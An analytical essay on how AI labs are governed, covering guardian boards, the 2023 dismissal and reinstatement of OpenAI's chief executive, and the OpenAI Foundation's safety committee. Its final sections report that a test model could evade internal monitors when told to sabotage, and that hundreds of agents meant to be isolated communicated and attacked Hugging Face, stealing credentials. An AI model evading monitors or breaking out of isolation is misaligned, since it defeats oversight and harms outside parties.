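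Guardians could also answer to somebody other than investors. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests giving a purpose trust a "golden share", which can outvote all other shares. A committee would run the trust, and its members would be either a representative sample of the public, picked by lot, or people elected by the company's stakeholders. Elected members would answer to the stakeholders who chose them, and members picked by lot would at least not choose their own successors. The committee might know little about AI and would depend heavily on expert advice, but investors could not dismiss it for being too cautious.

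### How much three companies can prove

Of the three companies, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors supposedly could not remove, and both had a public breakdown. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent had seemed equally likely beforehand, two failures out of two would still leave a 95 per cent range of about 29 to 99 per cent for the true rate. Even that range is valid only if an ice-cream maker and an AI lab are comparable cases.

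There is no comparison group either. Ordinary boards also fight their owners, dismiss popular executives and lose their shareholders money. Ben & Jerry's went about 20 years without an open conflict, and a conventional subsidiary with a strong political identity might not have done better. Fried and Reiter doubt that either breakdown would have happened under directors accountable to people with money at stake. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about two cases and does not show how often conventional boards fail.

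Anthropic's experience is even weaker evidence for the veto. Fried and Reiter are confident that the veto makes a breakdown less likely, but they do not know why Anthropic has avoided one so far. Other possible reasons they list include the company's youth, its particular leaders and the trust's limited powers. Gioino reports that Fried thinks another company might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

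The Ben & Jerry's case can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that the company's independent directors needed more power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that a company with a social purpose is in danger when its parent has different motives and nobody can check the parent. The independent directors had a veto over the trademark but did not control the staff, the money or the chief executive. Unilever defeated them by selling the part of the business they were trying to govern. On this reading, an investor veto would only have let Unilever win sooner.

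It is also doubtful that the directors' mission ended up worse off than if they had never tried, even though they failed to get what they wanted. If Unilever had been able to dismiss them in 2021, Zinger would almost certainly have kept selling the ice cream under his licence. The fight made his position permanent, which was a real setback, but it also won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers and human rights groups. According to the later lawsuit, Unilever has failed to pay some of that money.

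The story is still in dispute, and some of its sources have been involved in it. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports that Mittal has sued Unilever, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving. The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026) reports that Cohen says Magnum, the new owner, is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum insists that Ben & Jerry's remains a bold voice for social justice.

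If Magnum's changes to the bylaws were lawful, the owner could have removed the guardians all along, and Ben & Jerry's was never a proper example of guardians whom investors cannot remove. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality is in dispute, and that everyone behaved for more than four years as if the directors could not be removed. That is a fair answer about the damage to Unilever, but the directors' protection still failed once an owner was willing to attack it. The case is therefore at least as much evidence of the danger of weak guardians as of strong ones.

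### Foundations with a stake in the company

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter call these companies successful. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the drug maker's directors, although the company also has public investors. In 2025 the foundation replaced the company's board, and the power to do this is a serious check on management.

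Fried and Reiter think the example of Novo Nordisk should not reassure investors in OpenAI. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk relies on the company's dividends to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian causes. It also aims to give the company a stable basis for its business, which it can do just by keeping control. The foundation and Novo Nordisk's investors therefore both want the company to be profitable. The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter cite, distinguish companies that nonprofits control for income from companies they control to pursue a mission. They put Novo Nordisk in the first group, and find that it maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do.

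Similarly, a charitable trust holds about 80 per cent of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income from the company to support a school. Its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Even so, the trust's interests do not perfectly match those of other investors. Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which found that the trust's control imposed agency costs, losses that arise when the people in charge follow their own preferences.

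These examples are good evidence that a body without ordinary owners can supervise a large company. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop a chief executive from doing something dangerous and profitable, because the foundations have little reason to intervene. Foundation control also deters takeovers and activist shareholders, two of the usual threats to a poor chief executive, so if the foundation pays little attention, the chief executive may be freer than at an ordinary company.

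A financial stake gives a foundation a reason to watch the company closely, but also a reason to tolerate profitable risks. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so they have neither reason. The OpenAI Foundation has both to some degree, because it owned 26 per cent of the operating company after the 2025 restructuring, although its only official goal is to benefit humanity.

### Restraining chief executives and protecting investors

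A chief executive who diverts company money or secretly uses the company's best AI system for personal ends threatens investors as well as the public. Guardians and investors would both want to stop this, so an investor veto matters only when the two disagree. Investors could use the veto to get better directors if the guardians are protecting a bad chief executive. They could also use it to keep a chief executive who is reckless but very good at making money when the guardians want to dismiss that person.

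Fried and Reiter's standard for success does not distinguish between these cases. They count Altman's dismissal as a failure partly because it endangered investors, and any attempt to remove a chief executive whom investors value highly would do the same. Their other complaint, that the dismissal set back the directors' mission, is more relevant to whether guardians can restrain a chief executive.

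At Ben & Jerry's, the owner, Unilever, had much more power over the chief executive than the directors responsible for protecting the company's mission did. The directors' lawsuit accuses Unilever of removing a later chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal. If the directors are right, Unilever could restrain the chief executive effectively, but it used that power to limit the mission they were there to protect.

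Founders and employees who hold shares also count as investors, and the chief executive may be among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Amodei is one of those founders, so he would help decide whether the trustees meant to restrain him keep their power.

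## The attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In November 2023, no investor or founder could outvote OpenAI's directors. A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed the whole organisation, including the subsidiary that raised money and sold products, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

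On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. If those two had voted against the dismissal and any one of the four had joined them, the vote would have been tied 3–3.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says that by November 2023 he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025. Removal had not seemed feasible to him until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. So for a year or more, a director who thought Altman should go saw no point in proposing it, even though the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

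Much of the evidence about what followed comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. The claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

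### From the announcement to the settlement

The directors told hardly anyone except their lawyers what they were planning. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that on Thursday night the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon that he was dismissed. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

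OpenAI's public announcement (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, and that the directors had lost confidence in him. The directors gave no examples. The announcement also said Brockman would stay and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

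OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying, even more directly than this, that it would be consistent with the mission. He also remembers Toner telling the other directors over the weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had suggested it. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and thought the other directors were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

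By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready to create a new subsidiary for Altman. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team, an offer it later extended to all OpenAI's employees. Microsoft estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to match their pay and the shares that OpenAI had promised them but they did not yet own.

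On Monday the staff published a letter demanding that the directors resign and threatening to leave for Microsoft. According to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests, and they quoted the remark about the mission. The early counts in that headline and in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* were well short of unanimity. By Tuesday nearly all employees had signed, Silicon Republic reported. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair in the settlement, later said "over 95%" of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

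Sutskever was one of the signatories. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and he apologised on social media before he signed. At the trial he said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

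After Sutskever changed his mind, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a legal majority, as three of the four remaining directors. On Tuesday a person with direct knowledge of the talks told The Irish Times that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The board never did so, and OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor set out the terms of Altman's return. He became chief executive again but did not regain his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Taylor, D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers formed the new one. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new directors promised an independent review.

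Altman had sent Microsoft these three names before the deal was done and asked whether it could "live with it". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom he called "smart but so mercurial" and "too risky". Altman accepted Summers anyway. Nadella had objected to other candidates. At the trial he named two of them, Diane Greene (a former head of Google Cloud) and Bing Gordon (a former Amazon director), and said he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He added that OpenAI's board could have ignored him, according to GeekWire.

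### The directors' reasons

Toner explained the decision at length six months later, in The TED AI Show episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright, and she gave examples of varying seriousness.

The best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. McCauley later testified that she found this "extremely concerning", while Toner testified that she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed building a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release. The forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*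 gives him some support, citing Andrew Mayne's point that developers had had access to the underlying model since March 2022. Few people expected the launch to matter much, so the directors' learning of it from Twitter is, on its own, weak evidence that Altman was hiding something.

Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. The blog post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* clarifies that Altman withheld information about the fund and about ChatGPT but did not lie about either. Even so, his ownership of the fund was a conflict of interest that directors would normally expect to hear about.

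In her most important example, she said that on multiple occasions Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

Finally, Toner said that after she published a paper in October 2023 that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman may still have lied about what other directors thought, but wanting Toner to leave was not in itself a sign of bad faith.

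By then the directors were already considering dismissing Altman. Toner said two executives had said in October that they could not trust him, described "psychological abuse" and given the directors screenshots. She added that the executives had since tried to play down these conversations. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that she said at the trial that an approach from Sutskever was a starting point and that there was "no one single cause".

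Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo, probably at D'Angelo's request. He began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

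The memo was a poor basis for a dismissal that others would have to accept. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He wrote that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Toner later repeated that Y Combinator had fired Altman, but its co-founder Paul Graham denies this and says he asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

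Another passage accused Altman of lying about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. When asked in 2025, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. David Schizer, a nonprofit-governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe, but The Mendocino Voice notes that he was assuming the accusation was true. Sutskever said the episode taught him that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the people the memo named.

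Some of the second-hand evidence later became first-hand. In testimony played at the trial, Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour. Sutskever stood by the memo's central accusation, although he still owned an OpenAI stake that he valued at about $7 billion and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests are a reason to take his criticism of Altman seriously, and to treat his remarks that the board was "inexperienced" and its process "rushed" with a little more caution.

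### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and put the conflict down to "misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. He said he had returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people.

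The law firm WilmerHale carried out the most thorough inquiry. Between December 2023 and March 2024, its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

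WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons for it, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. But it also found that they had hurried, without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

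The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is weaker than it sounds, because WilmerHale also accepted that the board had discretion to dismiss him even if his conduct did not oblige it to. The finding about safety does not contradict Toner, who wrote after stepping down that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Fortune, 2023). But some of the information the directors felt they could not trust was about safety.

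The review's independence is harder to judge. Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman. Smith's alarm about Summers suggests that Microsoft did not regard him as a safe choice, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. But if the two men had concluded that Altman should go, they would have had to undo the settlement and risk a second walkout. Even honest supervisors might hesitate to conclude that unless the evidence was overwhelming.

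### Why legal power was not enough

Nobody found a legal defect in the dismissal. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI let it approve certain major decisions, including changes of structure and mergers, but GeekWire did not list the choice of chief executive among them. The directors could have kept Shear in charge for as long as they liked, but they had no way to make anyone work for him.

By Monday the directors had to either reverse their decision or risk losing most of the staff. Aghion and Tirole's principal who is harmed by overruling an agent faces the same choice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a director values an intact OpenAI under a trustworthy new chief executive at 100, an intact OpenAI under Altman with a partly new board at 60, and an OpenAI without most of its staff at 10. If the staff would leave with probability *p*, holding firm is worth 100 − 90*p* on average,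 which beats 60 only when *p* is below about 44 per cent. Microsoft's offer could have raised *p* above that threshold.

On Saturday, a director might have put *p* at 30 per cent, because hundreds of people leaving together would need somewhere to go, and a new company would have needed enormous computing power. Holding firm would then be worth 73, so the director should hold firm. If Microsoft's offer raised *p* to 70 per cent, holding firm would be worth only 37, and the director should give in, even with the same opinion of Altman. Toner described the real decision in similar terms. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her testimony that the offer "changed the calculus" and made the employees' threats much more credible.

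The offer probably also made a walkout worse for the mission, because staff who might otherwise have scattered among several employers could carry on together under Altman at a company with no nonprofit board above it. If that lowers the value of a walkout from 10 to −20, holding firm is worth 100 − 120*p*, and the director should give in once *p* exceeds a third.

The prospect of OpenAI's staff moving to Microsoft may explain why Toner told executives that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but agreed to Altman's return a few days later. Closing the lab might have served the mission if its leader could not be trusted and its work then stopped. It would have achieved much less if the same people continued that work at Microsoft.

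The directors' legal power still gave them some leverage, because Altman could not return to OpenAI without their agreement. Toner said employees had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, with no accountability and a board of his own choosing. The directors instead obtained a compromise in which D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats, and Altman submitted to a review. The board's influence over its own replacement was limited because Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new directors, but he did have to accept Summers.

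### Staff, money and the board's own mistakes

Staff were already resigning and promising to resign on the first weekend, before Nadella made his public offer on Sunday night, so Microsoft did not start the revolt. It did give employees somewhere to go. Few other companies could have done this as well, because Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff would not have had to start again. Nadella testified that he preferred that OpenAI survive, and that he feared losing its people to competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

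Employees' loyalty to Altman is much harder to separate from their financial interests. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a tender offer, and Toner said some stood to make a lot from it. The dismissal threatened that sale and the value of every share they kept. Microsoft's $25 billion, spread over several hundred people, would have come to tens of millions of dollars each on average, so leaving would have cost most of them little. But Toner also said that many employees loved their teams or their work and did not want the company to collapse. Sutskever, who had a large stake, testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

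Employees may also have signed because they were afraid. Toner said Altman had retaliated against critics, and that people who had had terrible experiences with him were scared to oppose his return. *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* points out that anyone deciding whether to sign could expect the list of names to become public, and could see from Sutskever's signature that Altman would probably win. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The 95 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted the crisis to end with Altman back in charge, but poor evidence of how many admired him or would have left. Altman later wrote that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee", and those who had resigned on Friday came back, so the threat to leave was never tested.

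The directors' poor preparation made things worse. They gave the interim chief executive less than a day's notice and replaced her within two days. They acted just before the share sale, when a dismissal threatened employees' finances most. They had a memo full of leads and apparently did not follow them up. Toner's defence is that Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board if he had any inkling of the plan, so each additional person they consulted was a risk. This reasonably explains why the directors kept the plan secret from Altman's allies, but not why they had so little ready to tell people once he knew.

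The directors' silence after the announcement was a separate mistake, since even a hasty decision can be explained fully. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from them about what Altman had done, and he suspected "jealousies". McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees had heard Altman's account but only a single sentence from the board. The directors may have felt unable to say more because much of their evidence came from Murati, who had to work with the people it concerned. After the struggle was over, Toner said nothing for months, on advice, while the WilmerHale investigation was under way.

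Employees probably threatened to walk out because of both loyalty and money, though this evidence does not show how much each mattered. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. The board's silence probably helped raise the share of employees who signed the letter from half to nearly all, because it gave undecided employees no reason to hold out. It is much less clear that an explanation would have saved the dismissal, because losing a large part of the staff, even if less than 95 per cent, would have put OpenAI in serious trouble.

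### Three readings of the reversal

OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority and a mission that outranked profit, and three of the four who dismissed Altman held no shares, yet Altman was reinstated within five days. The most pessimistic reading is that a board cannot restrain a chief executive whose staff and main investor want to keep him. But OpenAI's board had two disadvantages that not every lab's board would face. The company's partner had a licence to its technology and could hire its whole staff, and a share sale was about to close. Directors without those disadvantages who dismissed an equally popular chief executive would have a better chance of making the dismissal last, though employees at any leading lab could probably find other well-paid work.

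Another reading is that this board made mistakes and a better one could have succeeded. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, thought the directors meant well but were wrong to fire Altman, and that even a correct decision would have had to be explained clearly and convincingly to everyone affected. Better-prepared directors might have waited for the share sale to close, checked the memo's claims with a few witnesses and obtained signed statements. They could then have given Microsoft and the staff a detailed account within an hour of the dismissal. Putting Altman on leave during an outside investigation would have been less provocative than dismissing him immediately.

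Each of these steps had a drawback. Waiting would have given Altman more time to find out and to change the board's membership, which, by Toner's account, he was already trying to do in October. Interviewing witnesses would have increased the risk of a leak, and an open investigation would have given him weeks to organise resistance. Employees might also have read the evidence and still preferred Altman. The new directors had WilmerHale's findings and expressed full confidence in him, although they had strong reasons to avoid another crisis. Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, but it is impossible to tell from this case by how much.

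On the reading most favourable to Altman, employees and investors rightly checked a reckless board. The directors had heard only one side, had no plan for the company's survival, and within about two days were discussing a merger that would have put a rival's leaders in charge. Nobody had the legal power to remove the directors. Fried and Reiter's argument for an investor veto depends partly on this view. If the accusations were exaggerated, the revolt prevented a serious injustice and the loss of a valuable organisation.

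This argument has some merit, but the people who reversed the decision were badly placed to judge it. Most employees could not know what Altman had told the board, and many had money at stake. Nadella had a duty to Microsoft's shareholders, not to OpenAI's mission. "I didn't think the challenge was safety," he testified about choosing new directors. The threat of a walkout would have worked just as well against a careful board with solid proof, because it depended on how many people would leave, not on whether they were right. Staff and investors are therefore an unreliable check on a board, even if they are right that it is incompetent.

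The full WilmerHale report would help most in deciding whether the revolt was justified, because it would show which accusations the documents support and whether the inaccurate statements about safety were serious. A confidential survey could show whether employees who signed the letter in 2023 would still have signed after reading the sworn testimony of 2026, which would help in judging how much the board's silence mattered. It could also show how many signed out of fear, and Microsoft's records might show how many had taken real steps to join the company by Tuesday. Finding out whether boards in general can do better would require another lab's directors to dismiss a popular chief executive with verified evidence, published reasons and no share sale pending. If the staff still forced a reversal, it would be hard to keep blaming OpenAI's directors for the reversal there.

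## OpenAI's board and foundation since 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit can now also stop the release of a single model, through a committee of its directors. This is less disruptive than dismissing a popular chief executive, and staff are less likely to walk out over it, so a decision to stop a release might withstand the kind of pressure that reversed the 2023 dismissal. But the committee still depends on the company for information, and nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

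### The plan to separate the nonprofit from the company

In 2024 the directors who had taken over in November 2023 added Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and nonprofit leader, to the board, and OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin it. In May the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. Altman was one of the four directors leading the committee, according to OpenAI (2024), so the chief executive was helping to check his own decisions. Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined the board and the committee in August. In September Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair.

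In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants, with little meaningful control over the business. The nonprofit's directors could have decided how to spend its money but not who ran the lab.

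OpenAI wanted a new structure because it needed money and the old one capped investors' profits. Investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board, but they could make their money conditional on a change. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, said in 2025 that it might cut its planned investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Jesse Fried told Gioino that nobody chose OpenAI's arrangement as the ideal one, and that it was the best OpenAI could do once it needed funds and already had a nonprofit at the top.

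These conditions explain OpenAI's restructuring better than its attempt to end the nonprofit's oversight. The final version removed the profit cap but left the nonprofit in control, and Microsoft still accepted a 27 per cent stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Microsoft, at least, did not insist that the nonprofit lose control.

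On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then it had changed its plan, announcing in May that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation.

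The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this reversal partly to prompting by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Both had a legal role that the petitioners lacked. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets there. The account is plausible because OpenAI badly needed both officials not to object, even though officials have an interest in taking credit for a concession.

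Neither attorney general objected to the final plan in October 2025. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called it "a hastily arranged deal", though Jennings had opened her review a year earlier and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers the plan a major loss for the public but says the nonprofit kept a critical responsibility, which is to oversee safety.

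### What the foundation can do

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of the new company at the restructuring. Its control comes from separate rights, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with exceptions for one class of stock, create new shares that carry votes in director elections.

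The memorandum gives the foundation "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. This leaves open whether other stockholders can also remove directors. If they can, the foundation would still choose the replacements.

The foundation's power over the chief executive is indirect. If the company's board refused to dismiss a chief executive the foundation distrusted, the foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to do so. This extra step makes little difference while the two boards have nearly the same members, but it could delay a dismissal if the boards ever disagreed.

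The foundation's directors can also give up the Class N shares. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to weaken its rights over directors, change the company's mission or allow a change of control. It must also pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so one who objected might have to go to court.

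The memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, so they may not count stockholders' losses from a delay as a reason to release a model. They could still argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that the mission therefore favours release. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the rule applies.

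### How OpenAI decides to release a model

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests each new model's abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models, and it committed OpenAI to halting further development of any such model until OpenAI had specified them.

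The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Altman or a delegate can reject its advice. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee can then require further safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the framework's thresholds.

The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. OpenAI has not published the wording, so it is unclear whether the committee must approve every release or can only object. If its approval is required, the company cannot launch a model while members are still reviewing it. If it can only object, members have to notice a problem and act before the launch date. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter referred to a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that it at least looks at models before release.

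GPT-6 Astra has been OpenAI's most difficult release under this procedure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework later that month.

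On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. But it was still working out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it decided whether this model was safe enough. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised these safeguards instead of setting standards beforehand, as envisaged in the framework.

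OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Careful overseers could still have approved the release, since Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than the previous model in OpenAI's tests, or they could have asked for more time. Neither of OpenAI's September announcements mentions the committee, so the public does not know whether the committee asked for changes, approved the release unchanged, or had no part in the decision.

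### When the committee has delayed a model

Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. Although these were only requests, the committee could have ordered a halt if the company had refused.

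The dates of these two delays and the reasons for them are not public. Altman's lack of pushback could mean that he respects the committee, or that it has never asked for anything he minded much. A week's delay to a minor model would tell outsiders little about the committee's power. A real test would be a three-month delay to OpenAI's best model, against Altman's wishes and during a funding round, and there is no public sign of one.

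OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and quotes Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. But Altman was himself calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so OpenAI would have wanted to look careful. The delay is therefore not evidence that anyone can stop a chief executive who wants to go ahead, though it may well have made the model safer.

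### What the committee can find out

The power to halt releases was of little use in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The company took a week to realise that its models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

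The committee oversees model development as well as release, so it probably had the authority to stop the evaluation. But it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, which may improve oversight next time. A chief executive who wanted to use an unreleased model for private ends could also escape the committee's notice, because there would be no release for it to review.

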